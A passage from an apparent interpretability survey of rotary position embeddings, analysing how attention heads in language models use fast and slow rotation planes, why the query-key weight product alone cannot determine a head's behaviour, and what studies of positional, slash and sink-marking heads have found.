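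The planes of a head can also have different preferred offsets. If a key starts 1 radian ahead of the query in both planes of the two-plane head, the fast plane's preferred offset is 1 and the slow plane's is 100. The score is 1.55 at offset 1 but only 1.04 at offset 100, because the fast plane is about a quarter turn from its peak there. Over the first 300 offsets, the highest score is 1.99, at offset 89, which is close to the slow plane's peak and almost exactly on one of the fast plane's repeated peaks. Averaging the two preferred offsets would give about 50, where the score is 1.18. W_QK alone gives 1.08. The slow plane selects a region of the text and the fast plane selects tokens within it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) describes the same pattern for rotary attention in general.

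### Dimensions that don't rotate

Some models rotate only part of the head. Phi-1, a small language model from Microsoft, rotates 32 of its 64 head dimensions, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite rotates 64 of 192, while Llama-2-7B rotates all 128, according to Jonasson. Let r be the number of rotated dimensions. The remaining h − r dimensions enter the score as an ordinary dot product, so they add one constant matrix to the family:

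B(δ) = N + Σ_b [cos(ω_b δ) A_b + sin(ω_b δ) C_b], with N = Σ_j q_j k_jᵀ.

Here b runs over the r/2 rotary planes and j over the unrotated dimensions, with q_j and k_j the corresponding rows of W_Q and W_K. N has rank at most h − r. It plays the role of W_QK in a model without rotary embeddings, so any way of reading W_QK that works in such a model also works for N. At offset 0 the family gives W_QK = N + Σ_b A_b, which mixes the constant block with the cosine parts. Separating them requires W_Q and W_K themselves and knowing which rows the code rotates.

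An unrotated pair of dimensions is the same as a plane of frequency zero. Its cosine is always 1 and its sine always 0, so its cosine part applies at every offset and its sine part drops out. Barbero and colleagues' variant, p-RoPE, stops the rotation in the slowest planes, which moves their cosine parts into N.

The same formulas can include biases. Tran and colleagues handle Phi-1's biases by adding each one to its weight matrix as an extra row or column, which is equivalent to the extra coordinate that O'Desky gives every residual vector. The cosine and sine parts then grow by one row and one column. The new corner entry pairs the query bias with the key bias and contributes a score that depends only on the offset. A rotary head with biases can therefore prefer the previous token even if the tokens' residual vectors share no direction.

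### The product of the weights doesn't determine the head

Two heads can have exactly the same W_QK and attend differently. To see how, change the basis of the head space with any invertible h × h matrix M, replacing W_K by M W_K and W_Q by M⁻ᵀ W_Q, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. The product becomes W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ M W_K, which is W_QK again. In a model without rotary embeddings, this change has no effect on the head's attention. In a rotary model the rotation sits between the two weight matrices, and the form at offset δ becomes

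W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ R(−δ) M W_K.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) states that the changes that preserve all of B(δ) are a rotation and a positive rescaling within each plane. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a short proof.

If W_Q and W_K have full rank h, as trained weights almost always do, we can cancel them from the equation W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ R(−δ) M W_K = W_Qᵀ R(−δ) W_K, which leaves M⁻¹ R(−δ) M = R(−δ). So M must commute with R(−δ) for every δ. We can divide M into 2 × 2 blocks, each of which maps one rotation plane to another or to itself. A block that maps between planes rotating at different speeds must be zero, because otherwise its output would have to rotate at both speeds at once. A block that maps a plane to itself must commute with rotations of that plane, and the only invertible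 2 × 2 matrices that do so are rotations multiplied by a positive number.

These permitted changes don't affect the plane's contribution. Turning the query and the key by the same angle doesn't change the angle between them, and lengthening the key while shortening the query by the same factor doesn't change |q||k|, so A_b and C_b stay the same.

Swapping planes is a change that W_QK can't detect. Take the two-plane head again, with the three residual dimensions for verb, noun and article. Let the slow plane match verbs with nouns and the fast plane match nouns with articles:

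W_Q = [0 1 0; 0 0 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 0] and W_K = [0 0 1; 0 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 0].

The first two rows belong to the fast plane and the last two to the slow one. The product W_QK has two non-zero entries, both 1, for verb with noun and noun with article. If we swap the first two rows with the last two in both matrices, W_QK is unchanged, because a dot product doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But the slow plane now matches nouns with articles, and the fast plane matches verbs with nouns.

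| Offset δ | verb with noun, original head | verb with noun, planes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the text "the cat then quietly sat", "cat" is three tokens before "sat". If "then" and "quietly" have zero residual vectors, the original head gives "cat" a score of 1.00 and about 40% of the attention from "sat". The swapped head gives it a score of −0.99 and less than 9% of the attention, under half of the 20% it would get if the head attended to all five tokens equally.

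Every method from the first section that takes only W_QK as input gives the same result for both heads, including the token table, singular values and vectors, eigenvalues, and composition scores with earlier heads. No refinement of these methods can recover the difference between the heads, because W_QK does not contain it. This counterexample was built by hand with most of its weight rows set to zero, but the same problem arises in any full-rank head. Exchanging two planes that rotate at different speeds leaves W_QK unchanged but changes the forms at other offsets.

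### How much the product leaves open

An invertible h × h matrix has h² free entries, while the permitted changes have two free numbers per plane, or h in total. For a head with 64 dimensions, these counts are 4,096 and 64, so fixing W_QK leaves 4,032 dimensions along which the head's behaviour at non-zero offsets can vary. These dimensions describe how the head's matching directions are spread over the rotation speeds.

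The symmetry is larger in two cases. Yao and colleagues show that if several planes share one frequency, M can also mix those planes, for example by swapping two of them. In a partial rotary model, M can mix the unrotated dimensions with one another in any invertible way, as in a model without rotary embeddings, but it cannot mix them with the rotated ones.

*Power law graph attention* (2026) notes that the underlying algebra is classical and that earlier research had already connected it to rotary attention. The condition that M commute with the rotations also applies to designs that place a learned matrix between the rotated query and the rotated key. The score depends only on the offset between the tokens if that matrix commutes with every rotation; otherwise it also depends on their absolute positions.

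Tran and colleagues prove a stronger result about whole attention layers. If two rotary layers compute the same function on every input, they can differ only in the order of their heads, in the permitted rotations and rescalings of each plane, and in a change of basis between W_V and W_O, which the rotation doesn't affect. The theorem assumes full-rank weights, non-zero forms at every offset, and no two heads with the same family of forms. It confirms that the sine parts and the assignment of planes to speeds are properties of the function, since no change elsewhere in the layer can compensate for changing them.

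This restriction matters when rewriting weights without changing the model's output. *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for rotations of a model's internal bases that make its numbers easier to store at low precision. Rotary embeddings leave one free angle per plane between queries and keys, so a 64-dimensional head has 32 free angles, compared with 2,016 for an unrestricted rotation. The method ignores this symmetry because so few parameters can't do much to suppress outlying values. Rescaling the whole head by one number is always safe, because uniform rescaling commutes with every rotation. In grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that all of them must use the same factor, since changing the shared keys affects every head in the group.

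The symmetry also shows which quantities are meaningful. For a given pair of tokens, the product |q||k| and the angle φ_b in each plane are properties of what the head computes. The length of a key in one plane is arbitrary, because doubling that plane's rows of W_K and halving its rows of W_Q leaves every score unchanged. Rescaling the planes in this way by different factors also changes the cosine similarity between two complete keys without changing the scores. Barbero and colleagues and Jonasson both plot the lengths of queries and keys in each plane of trained models. These plots describe one particular set of weights, and a plane where the keys are long but the queries are short may matter little. Yao and colleagues accept that this kind of geometry is a fact about the model one has, but want evidence that it is stable across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion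 from it.

Although W_QK can mislead, one experiment by Tran and colleagues suggests that it still carries a good deal of identifying information about a head. They retrained the first attention layer of small six-layer image and text classifiers from several starting points, then tried to line up the copies so that averaging their weights would do little damage. They matched the four heads in one copy to those in another by comparing their OV matrices and their W_QK, adjusted for the softmax. In the rotary models, the pairing chosen this way ranked between 2.2 and 4.7 on average out of 24 possible pairings, depending on the dataset, where 1 is the best. However, the OV matrices may account for much of this result, and telling four heads apart is far easier than predicting where each of them attends.

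After the heads were paired, the planes inside each head still had to be aligned. The symmetry makes this easy because each plane can be aligned separately by solving for one number. Bento uses the same symmetry to build a weight-only score, ρ, for how strongly a head's forms depend on the offset. For any such score, the harm from using W_QK alone depends on how trained heads distribute their matches over fast and slow planes.

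## How do trained heads use the rotation?

For a single pair of tokens, plane b adds |q||k| cos(ω_b δ − φ_b) to the score. The lengths and the angle come from the two tokens, so every pair could in principle have its own preferred offset. In many heads of trained models, though, nearly all tokens have almost the same query and almost the same key. The lengths and angles then hardly vary from pair to pair, and the score becomes a function of the offset alone:

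K(δ) = Σ_b |q_b||k_b| cos(ω_b δ − φ_b).

Several groups have found heads of this kind, and others that combine a preferred offset with a preference for certain tokens. Most of the evidence comes from activations, which are the queries, keys and attention weights a model computes as it processes text. The learned weights alone have provided much less evidence, because the typical query and key also depend on the contents of the residual stream.

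### The typical query and the typical key

Let q̄ and k̄ be the averages of a head's queries and keys over a text, taken before the rotation. Let q′ be one destination's query minus q̄, and k′ be one source's key minus k̄. The score (q̄ + q′)ᵀ R(−δ) (k̄ + k′) then expands into four terms.

| Term | Formula | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| offset term | q̄ᵀ R(−δ) k̄ | the offset only |
| destination term | q′ᵀ R(−δ) k̄ | the offset and the destination token |
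| source term | q̄ᵀ R(−δ) k′ | the offset and the source token |
| matching term | q′ᵀ R(−δ) k′ | the offset and both tokens |

The offset term is K(δ) for the average query and key. In a plane that doesn't turn, the offset and destination terms add the same amount to every source's score, so the softmax cancels them. Such a plane can affect attention only through the source and matching terms.

Jonasson studied the offset term by itself. He recorded the queries and keys of Phi-1, averaged them in each plane over all positions of a text, and added up the resulting cosines. For the head he examined most closely, the sum is highest at the first three offsets and then falls quickly, much like the attention he recorded. He expects the averages to represent a head well because the planes with the longest queries and keys also have the most stable angles. The averages miss a few tokens whose keys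 point in very different directions.

### Heads that attend at a fixed offset

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues looked for positional heads in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google whose heads have 128 planes each. They ran it on ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged the lengths of the queries and keys in each plane. In the first layer, two heads stood out for their long keys in the fastest planes. In one head, each token attends to itself, and in the other, each token attends to the previous one. Long keys in the fastest planes also led them to positional heads elsewhere in the model, and to a head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B in which each token attends to itself.

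Barbero and colleagues then compared each score with |q||k|/√h, the score a token would get if its query and key lined up perfectly after the rotation. In the first-layer head that attends to its own token, six tokens of a short prompt reached 70 to 81% of this maximum. In the previous-token head, seven tokens reached only 18 to 45%. They attribute the difference to the previous-token head's harder task, since the key must be one step ahead of the query in every plane. Attention is still sharp, because for each of the seven tokens, the previous token's score exceeded the token's own by more than 10, which makes its weight over 20,000 times larger. But a few tokens from one prompt are weak evidence for their claim that Gemma has learned something strikingly similar to the construction in their proof, where query and key line up completely.

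*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of such heads. A head that always attends at the same offset draws a diagonal line, or slash, on a plot of attention weights. The researchers ran Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 500 long prompts, cut to 6,000 tokens each, and selected every head with an average attention weight of at least 0.1 at one offset. This criterion is loose, since a head can qualify with 90% of its attention elsewhere. All three models have such heads at offsets below 5. When the researchers replaced the prompts with random tokens, most of the selected heads kept more than half of their average weight at that offset, and many gained weight there, so their preference for it can't depend on the meaning of the text.

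The paper attributes these heads to two conditions. The first is that a head's queries are nearly the same for every token, and so are its keys. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues stacked a head's queries into a matrix with one row per token and divided the largest squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values. They did the same for the keys. The ratio is 1 if all the rows are multiples of a single vector. In each model, the average ratio over the selected heads was above 0.9 for the queries or for the keys, and it was lower for heads in general. The lengths of queries and keys varied by at most 12% of their mean.

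Under the four-way split, this evidence does not quite support the conclusion, because a head's score depends on the offset alone only if its queries and keys are both nearly constant. If only the keys are nearly constant, the destination term remains, and the offset with the highest score can still depend on the destination token. If only the queries are nearly constant, the source term remains.

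The second condition concerns the frequencies. Once queries and keys are nearly constant, the position of the peak depends on which planes have the largest amplitudes and on their angles. Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 planes into fast, medium and slow groups, stopped the rotation in six planes of one group at a time, and measured how much attention each head still gave to its preferred offset. That attention fell most when they stopped fast planes, less when they stopped medium planes, and least when they stopped slow planes.

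The result for the slow planes follows almost entirely from arithmetic. In Llama 3, with a base of 500,000, the fastest plane of the slow group turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, so stopping its rotation can't noticeably change the scores at offsets 0 to 4. The test shows that slow planes don't place the peak, which the cosine formula already implies, but it provides little evidence about what else they do for the head.

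Cheng and colleagues also found slashes at much longer distances. Three heads in the first three layers of Qwen2.5-7B have them at offsets of 937, 804 and 1,934. The average attention weights there are around 0.001, so the researchers lowered their threshold to that value and searched offsets from 500 to 5,000. Attention spread evenly over all available tokens would give about 0.0002 to 0.0005 at those offsets, so the threshold is only two to six times that. The queries and keys of these heads are also nearly constant, and the slashes persist on random tokens. The effects look real, but much weaker than those of a previous-token head.

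### What the slash theorem proves

Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce a head of this kind. Their theorem concerns a two-layer, attention-only transformer with one head per layer. Each prompt alternates inputs and labels, then ends with one more input, the question. The labels come from a linear function that changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to find an earlier input equal to the question and copy its label. Every token vector has a part shared by all tokens and a part for its own content.

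The theorem assumes that the planes holding the shared part have frequencies whose cosines sum to a nearly constant value at all offsets except zero, where the sum spikes. It also assumes that the planes holding the content hardly rotate over the whole prompt. Under these conditions, gradient descent first trains the first-layer head to attend to the previous token, which for a label is its input. The share of attention that goes elsewhere shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N for prompts of N tokens. The second-layer head then learns to attend to labels whose inputs match the question, and the error becomes small. Together the two heads form an induction circuit. If the data placed each label several tokens after its input, the same proof would show that the first-layer head learns to attend at that longer offset.

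The spike explains why several frequencies are necessary. The trained query only has to turn the shared part to move the spike from offset 0 to offset 1, which gives all other offsets almost equal, lower scores. To check the assumption, Cheng and colleagues took the planes that contribute most in the three real models, added their cosines with equal weight, and found a similar spike.

The proof assumes that the first-layer weights are zero except where they read the shared part, that the keys stay fixed, and that the two layers train one after the other. Gradient descent therefore has to find the right offset, but it doesn't have to learn that the head should ignore content. The theorem shows that the two conditions are sufficient in this setting, but it doesn't show whether large models form their previous-token heads the same way.

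### Do diagonal patterns need fast planes?

In *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that diagonal lines don't have to come from the fastest planes. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they found that a head's attention forms regular patterns when its queries change little from one token to the next. If the keys are also similar to one another, the pattern is a diagonal. In one Qwen head with a strong diagonal, the similarity was 0.99 for queries and 0.96 for keys. Their condition for a diagonal doesn't include the frequency. When a single plane dominates a head, they predict several parallel diagonals, spaced by the number of tokens the plane takes to make a full turn. They confirmed this spacing by changing the dominant plane and the base.

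Much of this disagreement is about how narrow a diagonal has to be. With a constant query and key, a slowly rotating plane produces a broad band of high scores. It can produce a diagonal one token wide only if the query and key have very large norms in that plane.

Trained models use the fastest planes for their positional heads, but an experiment by Barbero and colleagues suggests that they can do nearly as well without them. They trained Gemma 2B models from scratch and compared validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). A model without rotation in the fastest quarter of its planes reached 4.459 on Wikipedia, compared with 4.463 for ordinary rotary embeddings. On FlanV2, a collection of instruction data, it was slightly worse, at 6.468 against 6.443. The fastest plane still rotating in that model turns by about 0.1 radians per token and loses only 0.5% of its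 strength one token away from its peak.

### Slow planes that hold down distant tokens

Queries and keys are usually longest in the slow planes. Barbero and colleagues found that in every layer of Gemma 7B, they are longest on average in the slowest planes. Jonasson found the same pattern in Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and offers an explanation that relies on the offset term.

He calls a plane a rotary offset feature if its part of the offset term is lower at every later offset in the model's context than it is at offset 0. For this to hold, the plane must not complete a full turn within the context length L, since its contribution would then return to its starting value. This gives

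ω_b < 2π/L.

The angle matters too. The contribution cos(ω_b δ − φ_b) falls from the start only if φ_b lies between π and 2π, and it climbs back to its starting value when ω_b δ reaches 2φ_b − 2π. It stays below that value throughout the context if

φ_b > π + ω_b L/2.

In the Phi-1 head that Jonasson examined, plane 12 of 16 (numbering from 0) meets both conditions. It turns by 0.001 radians per token, or about 2 radians over the 2,048-token context. Its contribution to the score is about −35 at offset 0 and falls as the offset grows. Over the first 50 tokens it is nearly constant, so it cancels in the softmax. Further away, it lowers the scores at offsets where the faster planes line up again. Without it, the head would attend to some of those distant tokens.

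Jonasson tested the two bounds on all heads of the three models. He treated a plane as an outlier if the average length of its keys exceeded 6. Between 92 and 97% of the outliers were slow enough to meet the first bound, compared with 28 to 31% of all planes. Between 66 and 88% of the outliers also met the angle bound, which allows roughly a third of the possible angles. Loosening that bound by 0.1 radians raised the share to between 84 and 94%. The angles are the better evidence because key lengths in a single plane are arbitrary, unlike the angle between query and key.

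### Slow planes that mark special tokens

The same slow plane of the Phi-1 head also responds to content. Of the more than 800 tokens in the text, only the end-of-text marker at the start and the first line break have keys that point in roughly the same direction as the average query in this plane. The plane contributes positively to the attention scores of these two tokens and negatively to all others, so the two receive a large share of the attention from all later tokens. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. In the four-way split, a sink belongs to the source term, which is why Jonasson's averages don't show it.

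Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise uses the beginning-of-text marker as a sink. The scores are about 7 for an apostrophe one token back, about 2 for the marker, and between 0 and −12 for everything else. The keys are active in the fastest planes, which the researchers think detect an apostrophe directly before the destination. A slow plane handles the marker.

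This slow plane is number 118, counting from 0, and turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. The typical query is (−4.1, 11.3) and the typical key of an ordinary token is (11.2, −3.5), so their dot product is −85.5. The marker's key is (−2.5, 1.3), which gives +24.9 with the same query. The model divides these dot products by √256, which gives about −5.3 and +1.6.

For an ordinary token, the angle from query to key is 4.06 radians. As the distance grows to Gemma's full context of 8,192 tokens, the plane turns by 1.68 radians, so its contribution starts at −85, falls to −141 about 4,500 tokens away, and rises only to −102 at the end. For the marker, the angle is 0.74 radians and the contribution stays between 20 and 34. The marker therefore stands out at every distance the model can handle. The angle of ordinary tokens also meets Jonasson's bound, which requires more than 3.98 radians in this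 plane. This plane, which Barbero and colleagues described as a channel for meaning, thus also fits Jonasson's definition of a feature that suppresses distant tokens. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with only one plane can't keep attending to a chosen token if the text is long enough, because the plane eventually turns too far.

### The frequency band

In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked where these long queries and keys appear. They recorded queries and keys in models from the Gemma, Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen3 and Phi-3 families. For each token they found the plane with the longest key, then took the plane that came up most often over the text and averaged that plane's number over all heads and layers. Every model has a band of high values at some slow plane, and fine-tuning a model to extend its context hardly moves this band.

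A plane's number means little by itself, because the models have different bases and head sizes. To make the models comparable, the table gives the turn that the band in each model completes over the training length, calculated from the published band numbers, bases and training lengths. It also includes the two individual heads from the earlier studies for comparison.

| Model | Plane | Planes per head | Training length | Turn over that length (radians) |
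|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1, one head | 12 | 16 | 2,048 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 7B, apostrophe head | 118 | 128 | 8,192 | 1.7 |
| Gemma, average | 116.7 | 128 | 8,192 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2, average | 53.5 | 64 | 4,096 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3, average | 43.4 | 64 | 8,192 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3, average | 51.0 | 64 | 40,960 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3, average | 36.7 | 64 | 8,192 | 3.0 |

All of these planes complete less than half a turn, well within Jonasson's first bound. The models' bases differ by a factor of 100 and their training lengths by a factor of 20, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The band that heads learn to use seems to depend on how far a plane turns over the training text.

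Oka and colleagues try to derive the position of the band. They assume that it forms in the plane whose cosine varies most over the training length L, which is the one that turns by about 3.66 radians over that length. For a head with h/2 planes, this is plane number (h/2) log_base(L/3.66). The formula gives 107 for Gemma, 49 for Llama-2, 38 for Llama-3, 43 for Qwen3 and 36 for Phi-3. The measured numbers are all higher, by up to 10 planes, and Oka and colleagues multiply the predictions by about 1.1 to close the gap.

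The formula fits less well for the paper's own small models, which were trained on Wikipedia text. With a training length of 2,048 tokens and a base of 500,000, it gives plane 31, but the measured average was 16.6. Averaging over heads that use different planes could account for some of this difference. The evidence for the direction of the effect is clearer than the evidence for the formula. Longer training texts moved the band to slower planes at the usual base of 10,000, and larger bases moved it to planes with lower numbers. The band was absent after the first pass through the data and present by the sixth.

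### Positional heads and symbolic heads

The heads described so far have an offset term, and some also have a source term. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) studies heads in which the destination token determines the offset. The model is a 12-layer rotary transformer with one head per layer, trained on two puzzles with the same structure. In the number puzzle, the last token is a number specifying how many tokens to go back. The token found there may be another number, and after one to four hops the model reaches the letter it has to output. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of symbols, and the second symbol of one pair is the first symbol of the pair to visit next.

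A head is positional on a given input if its recorded attention stays on the same places when the tokens are shuffled, and symbolic if the attention moves with the tokens. In both the number puzzle and the letter puzzle, accuracy peaked only once the heads had become purely positional or purely symbolic. The number puzzle required both kinds of head, while the letter puzzle required only symbolic ones. The model learned the number puzzle one hop at a time, as more positional heads formed, but it learned all lengths of the letter puzzle at almost the same time.

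A positional head for the number puzzle needs only one plane. All keys point in the same direction, and the query of the token "3" is angled to align with them exactly three tokens back. The score depends on the destination token and the offset, so it combines the offset and destination terms. In one layer of the trained model, the queries and keys in the most important plane had this arrangement. Such a head has no single preferred offset, although its keys are as uniform as those of a previous-token head.

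A symbolic head matches symbols in a plane that rotates too slowly to disrupt the match. Urrutia and colleagues compare how well the two constructions tolerate longer texts by bounding the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. For the positional head, the gap is at most 2π²/n² in a text of n tokens, because n offsets share one circle and two of them must lie within an angle of 2π/n. For the symbolic head with an alphabet of a symbols and frequency ω, the gap is at most 1 − cos(2π/a − nω). The trained models' second layers used frequencies of 0.8 radians per token for numbers and 0.0027 for letters. With these frequencies and an alphabet of eight, the bounds at 100 tokens are 0.002 for the positional head and 0.13 for the symbolic head.

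The trained models' results were consistent with these bounds. Accuracy on the letter puzzle stayed above 90% in texts of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the models failed on the number puzzle almost as soon as texts exceeded the training length. The bounds apply only to the one-plane constructions. A head that combines several planes can separate neighbouring offsets over a much longer range, as previous-token heads do in texts of thousands of tokens.

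Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions of both puzzles to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without reasoning. At 100 tokens, accuracy was below 0.1 on numbers and above 0.65 on letters. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the models' developers don't publish how they encode position, and a model can fail to count back 40 tokens for many reasons.

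### Which frequencies carry content?

Barbero and colleagues proposed that fast planes encode position and slow planes encode meaning. Later studies support parts of this proposal and contradict other parts.

| Study | Models | Type of evidence | Fast planes | Slow planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbero and colleagues | Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2B trained from scratch | activations, training runs | own-token and previous-token heads | longest queries and keys, which mark certain tokens |
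| Jonasson | Phi-1, Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | activations | preference for nearby offsets | hold down distant tokens and mark sinks |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | activations, plus weights and embeddings in the first layer | place the peak of fixed-offset heads | hardly affect that peak |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | activations | not required for diagonals | keep attention on the same few tokens |
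| Oka and colleagues | five model families, plus small models trained from scratch | activations, perplexity | rotation is essential | rotation is unnecessary beyond the band |
| Urrutia and colleagues | 12-layer model with one head per layer | activations, hand-built weights | number puzzle | letter puzzle |

The sharpest disagreement is about the slowest planes. Barbero and colleagues think the model uses them to carry content, while Oka and colleagues conclude that the model uses the planes beyond the band only weakly. Both conclusions rely on the same intervention, stopping the rotation in the slowest planes and changing nothing else.

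In the training runs by Barbero and colleagues, stopping the rotation in the slowest quarter of the planes changed perplexity from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia and from 6.443 to 6.442 on FlanV2. Oka and colleagues instead stopped the rotation in finished models. Llama-3's perplexity stayed at 2.29 without rotation in the slowest quarter of the planes, all of which lie beyond the band, but rose to 84.5 without rotation in the slowest half, which includes the band. Llama-2's perplexity rose only from 2.54 to 2.58 without rotation in the slowest tenth, but exceeded 100 without it in the slowest quarter. Phi-3's perplexity rose from 2.84 to 46 without rotation in the slowest tenth, possibly because the model alternates between dense and sparse attention.

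Stopping a plane's rotation leaves its dot product in place, which can match content as well as before or better. So if perplexity doesn't change, the model doesn't need these planes to rotate, but they may carry a great deal of content or none. Deleting the dot products would distinguish the two cases. Llama-2 and Llama-3 do fail when they lose the rotation in and around the band, so its slow rotation matters. This fits Jonasson's account better than a pure content channel, although the intervention also stopped planes that rotate somewhat faster than the band.

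The apostrophe head doesn't divide cleanly into slow planes for content and fast planes for position either. Its slow plane separates one special token from all the others, which is a very crude distinction in content. The head appears to make the finer distinction of recognising an apostrophe in the fast planes, because the apostrophe counts only if it is exactly one token back. Planes of any speed can carry content, but their speed limits the distances over which the content match holds.

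### How much do the weights predict?

Chen and Yan (2024), in *What Rotary Position Embedding Can Tell Us*, argue that the angle between a plane's two rows of W_Q indicates what the plane does. If the rows are far from orthogonal, the plane attends strongly at a certain distance and responds less to the input, which they link to basic syntax. If the rows are nearly orthogonal, the plane is more flexible about distance, which they link to meaning. They also found that fine-tuning mainly changes the nearly orthogonal pairs of rows. By training only these pairs, they adapted Llama-2 with fewer trained parameters and no loss in performance.

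If the two rows are parallel, every destination vector produces a query along the same line in the plane, and only the query's length and sign can vary. If the keys are also confined to a line, the angle φ_b is fixed up to half a turn. Orthogonal rows, however, don't guarantee that query directions vary widely. With rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), for example, most queries still point mainly along the first coordinate because the first row is three times as long.

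The angle also depends on the choice of axes in the plane, which doesn't affect the scores. Turning this plane's queries and keys by 45 degrees changes the rows to (3, −1)/√2 and (3, 1)/√2, which are only 37 degrees apart. Training may favour particular axes, which would still make the angles useful in practice, but they aren't a property of the head's behaviour.

The offset term has a more direct link to the weights. The average query is W_Q times the average residual vector x̄, taken after normalisation, and the average key is W_K times the same vector. In a head without biases, this gives

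K(δ) = x̄ᵀ B(δ) x̄.

Once x̄ is known, the weights determine the whole curve, including its peak. But x̄, one vector per layer, describes activations, and the head's weights don't contain it. W_Q and W_K alone don't even show whether the curve dominates the head's scores. Cheng and colleagues found that in their fixed-offset heads, neither matrix is close to rank one, and neither are the residual vectors. The queries and keys are nearly constant only because of how the matrices and residual vectors combine when multiplied.

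In the first layer, the input vectors are the token embeddings, so the heads can be analyzed without running the model on text. Cheng and colleagues passed the entire vocabulary through the first-layer heads of the three models. In Gemma-7B and, less strictly, in Llama3-8B, the embeddings lie close to a cone, meaning they all make about the same angle with one axis. The fixed-offset heads amplify that axis more than any other direction, which makes the queries or keys of different tokens nearly parallel.

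One paper attributes the uniform queries and keys in Qwen2.5-7B to large bias vectors, which are also weights, but it also describes the measured biases as much smaller than the part that comes from the tokens. Even in the first layer, the average over the vocabulary only approximates the average over real text, because a few common tokens make up most of any real text.

In deeper layers, x̄ depends on everything the earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so one has to run the model to find it. The choice of text may not matter much, since the fixed-offset heads that Cheng and colleagues selected mostly kept their offsets on random tokens. The source, destination and matching terms require more specific information. For example, to predict that a head attends to apostrophes or to the marker at the beginning of a text, one needs to know how the residual stream represents those tokens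 at that layer.

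## When can one matrix stand in for all offsets?

Token tables, singular values and eigenvalues are each computed from a single matrix. A rotary head has thousands of matrices, one for each offset, so applying these methods to it requires a substitute. Two heads can share W_QK and attend differently, so no substitute built from W_QK alone is right for every head, but one may be accurate enough for a particular head. The simplest substitute is the zero-offset matrix B(0), which is the plain product W_QK. Another is the average of B(δ) over offsets 0 to N − 1. One can also keep B(δ) at a few chosen offsets and read each matrix separately.

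The table shows how much compute it takes to fill a token table for a head of dimension 128 and a vocabulary of 50,000. Each of the 2.5 billion entries takes 128 multiplications.

| Substitute | Tables to read | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| zero-offset matrix | 1 | 320 billion |
| window average | 1 | 320 billion |
| five sampled offsets | 5 | 1.6 trillion |
| every offset from 0 to 8,191 | 8,192 | 2.6 quadrillion |

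### How quickly the zero-offset matrix goes wrong

Using B(0) at offset δ leaves out the rotation. In plane b, this changes the score by at most

2 |sin(ω_b δ/2)| · |q||k|,

which is about ω_b δ |q||k| while the angle is small. In a head with 64 planes and a base of 10,000, the error stays within 10% of |q||k| for 48 planes at offset 1, but for only 16 planes at offset 100. Trained heads usually have their longest queries and keys in slow planes, which helps. B(0) describes the band that Oka and colleagues found in Gemma to within 10% for roughly the first 450 tokens.

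The zero-offset matrix therefore suits heads that distinguish sources using slow planes, such as the symbol-matching heads that learned the letter puzzle. It fails on heads that rely on fast planes. In the extreme case of a previous-token head, nearly all the keys are the same, so any single matrix gives sources at every offset nearly the same score.

### What O'Desky measured at offset 0

O'Desky uses the zero-offset matrix for the two rotary models in his survey, Pythia-70m with 48 heads and Mistral-Small-24B with 1,280. Together they have 14% of the 9,512 heads. The other twelve models have one bilinear form per head, so they don't require choosing an offset. The choice matters less for Pythia, which rotates only 16 of each head's 64 dimensions, than for Mistral, which rotates all 128.

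One of his measures is symmetric energy, the share of a matrix's squared Frobenius norm that lies in its symmetric part. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix, 0 for an antisymmetric one, and on average just above one half for the product of random query and key weights. In every model, 76% to 99% of heads exceed this random baseline.

O'Desky also compares the sizes of the positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part. Sorted from largest to smallest, the two lists are roughly proportional, with a median relative error of 0.13. He then groups heads into three types. In the first, the positive eigenvalues are clearly larger, so the head tends to score a token highly with tokens like itself. In the second, the negative eigenvalues are larger, and in the third, the two sides nearly match.

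In Mistral, 37% of heads are of the positive type, 10% are of the negative type and 54% are nearly matched. In Pythia the shares are 19%, 31% and 50%. In the two BLOOM models, which use ALiBi, 50% and 55% of heads are nearly matched, compared with 6% to 34% in the ten models with learned position vectors. The way a model receives position may explain this gap, but so could differences in data or training, since those ten models come from only two families, GPT-2 and OPT.

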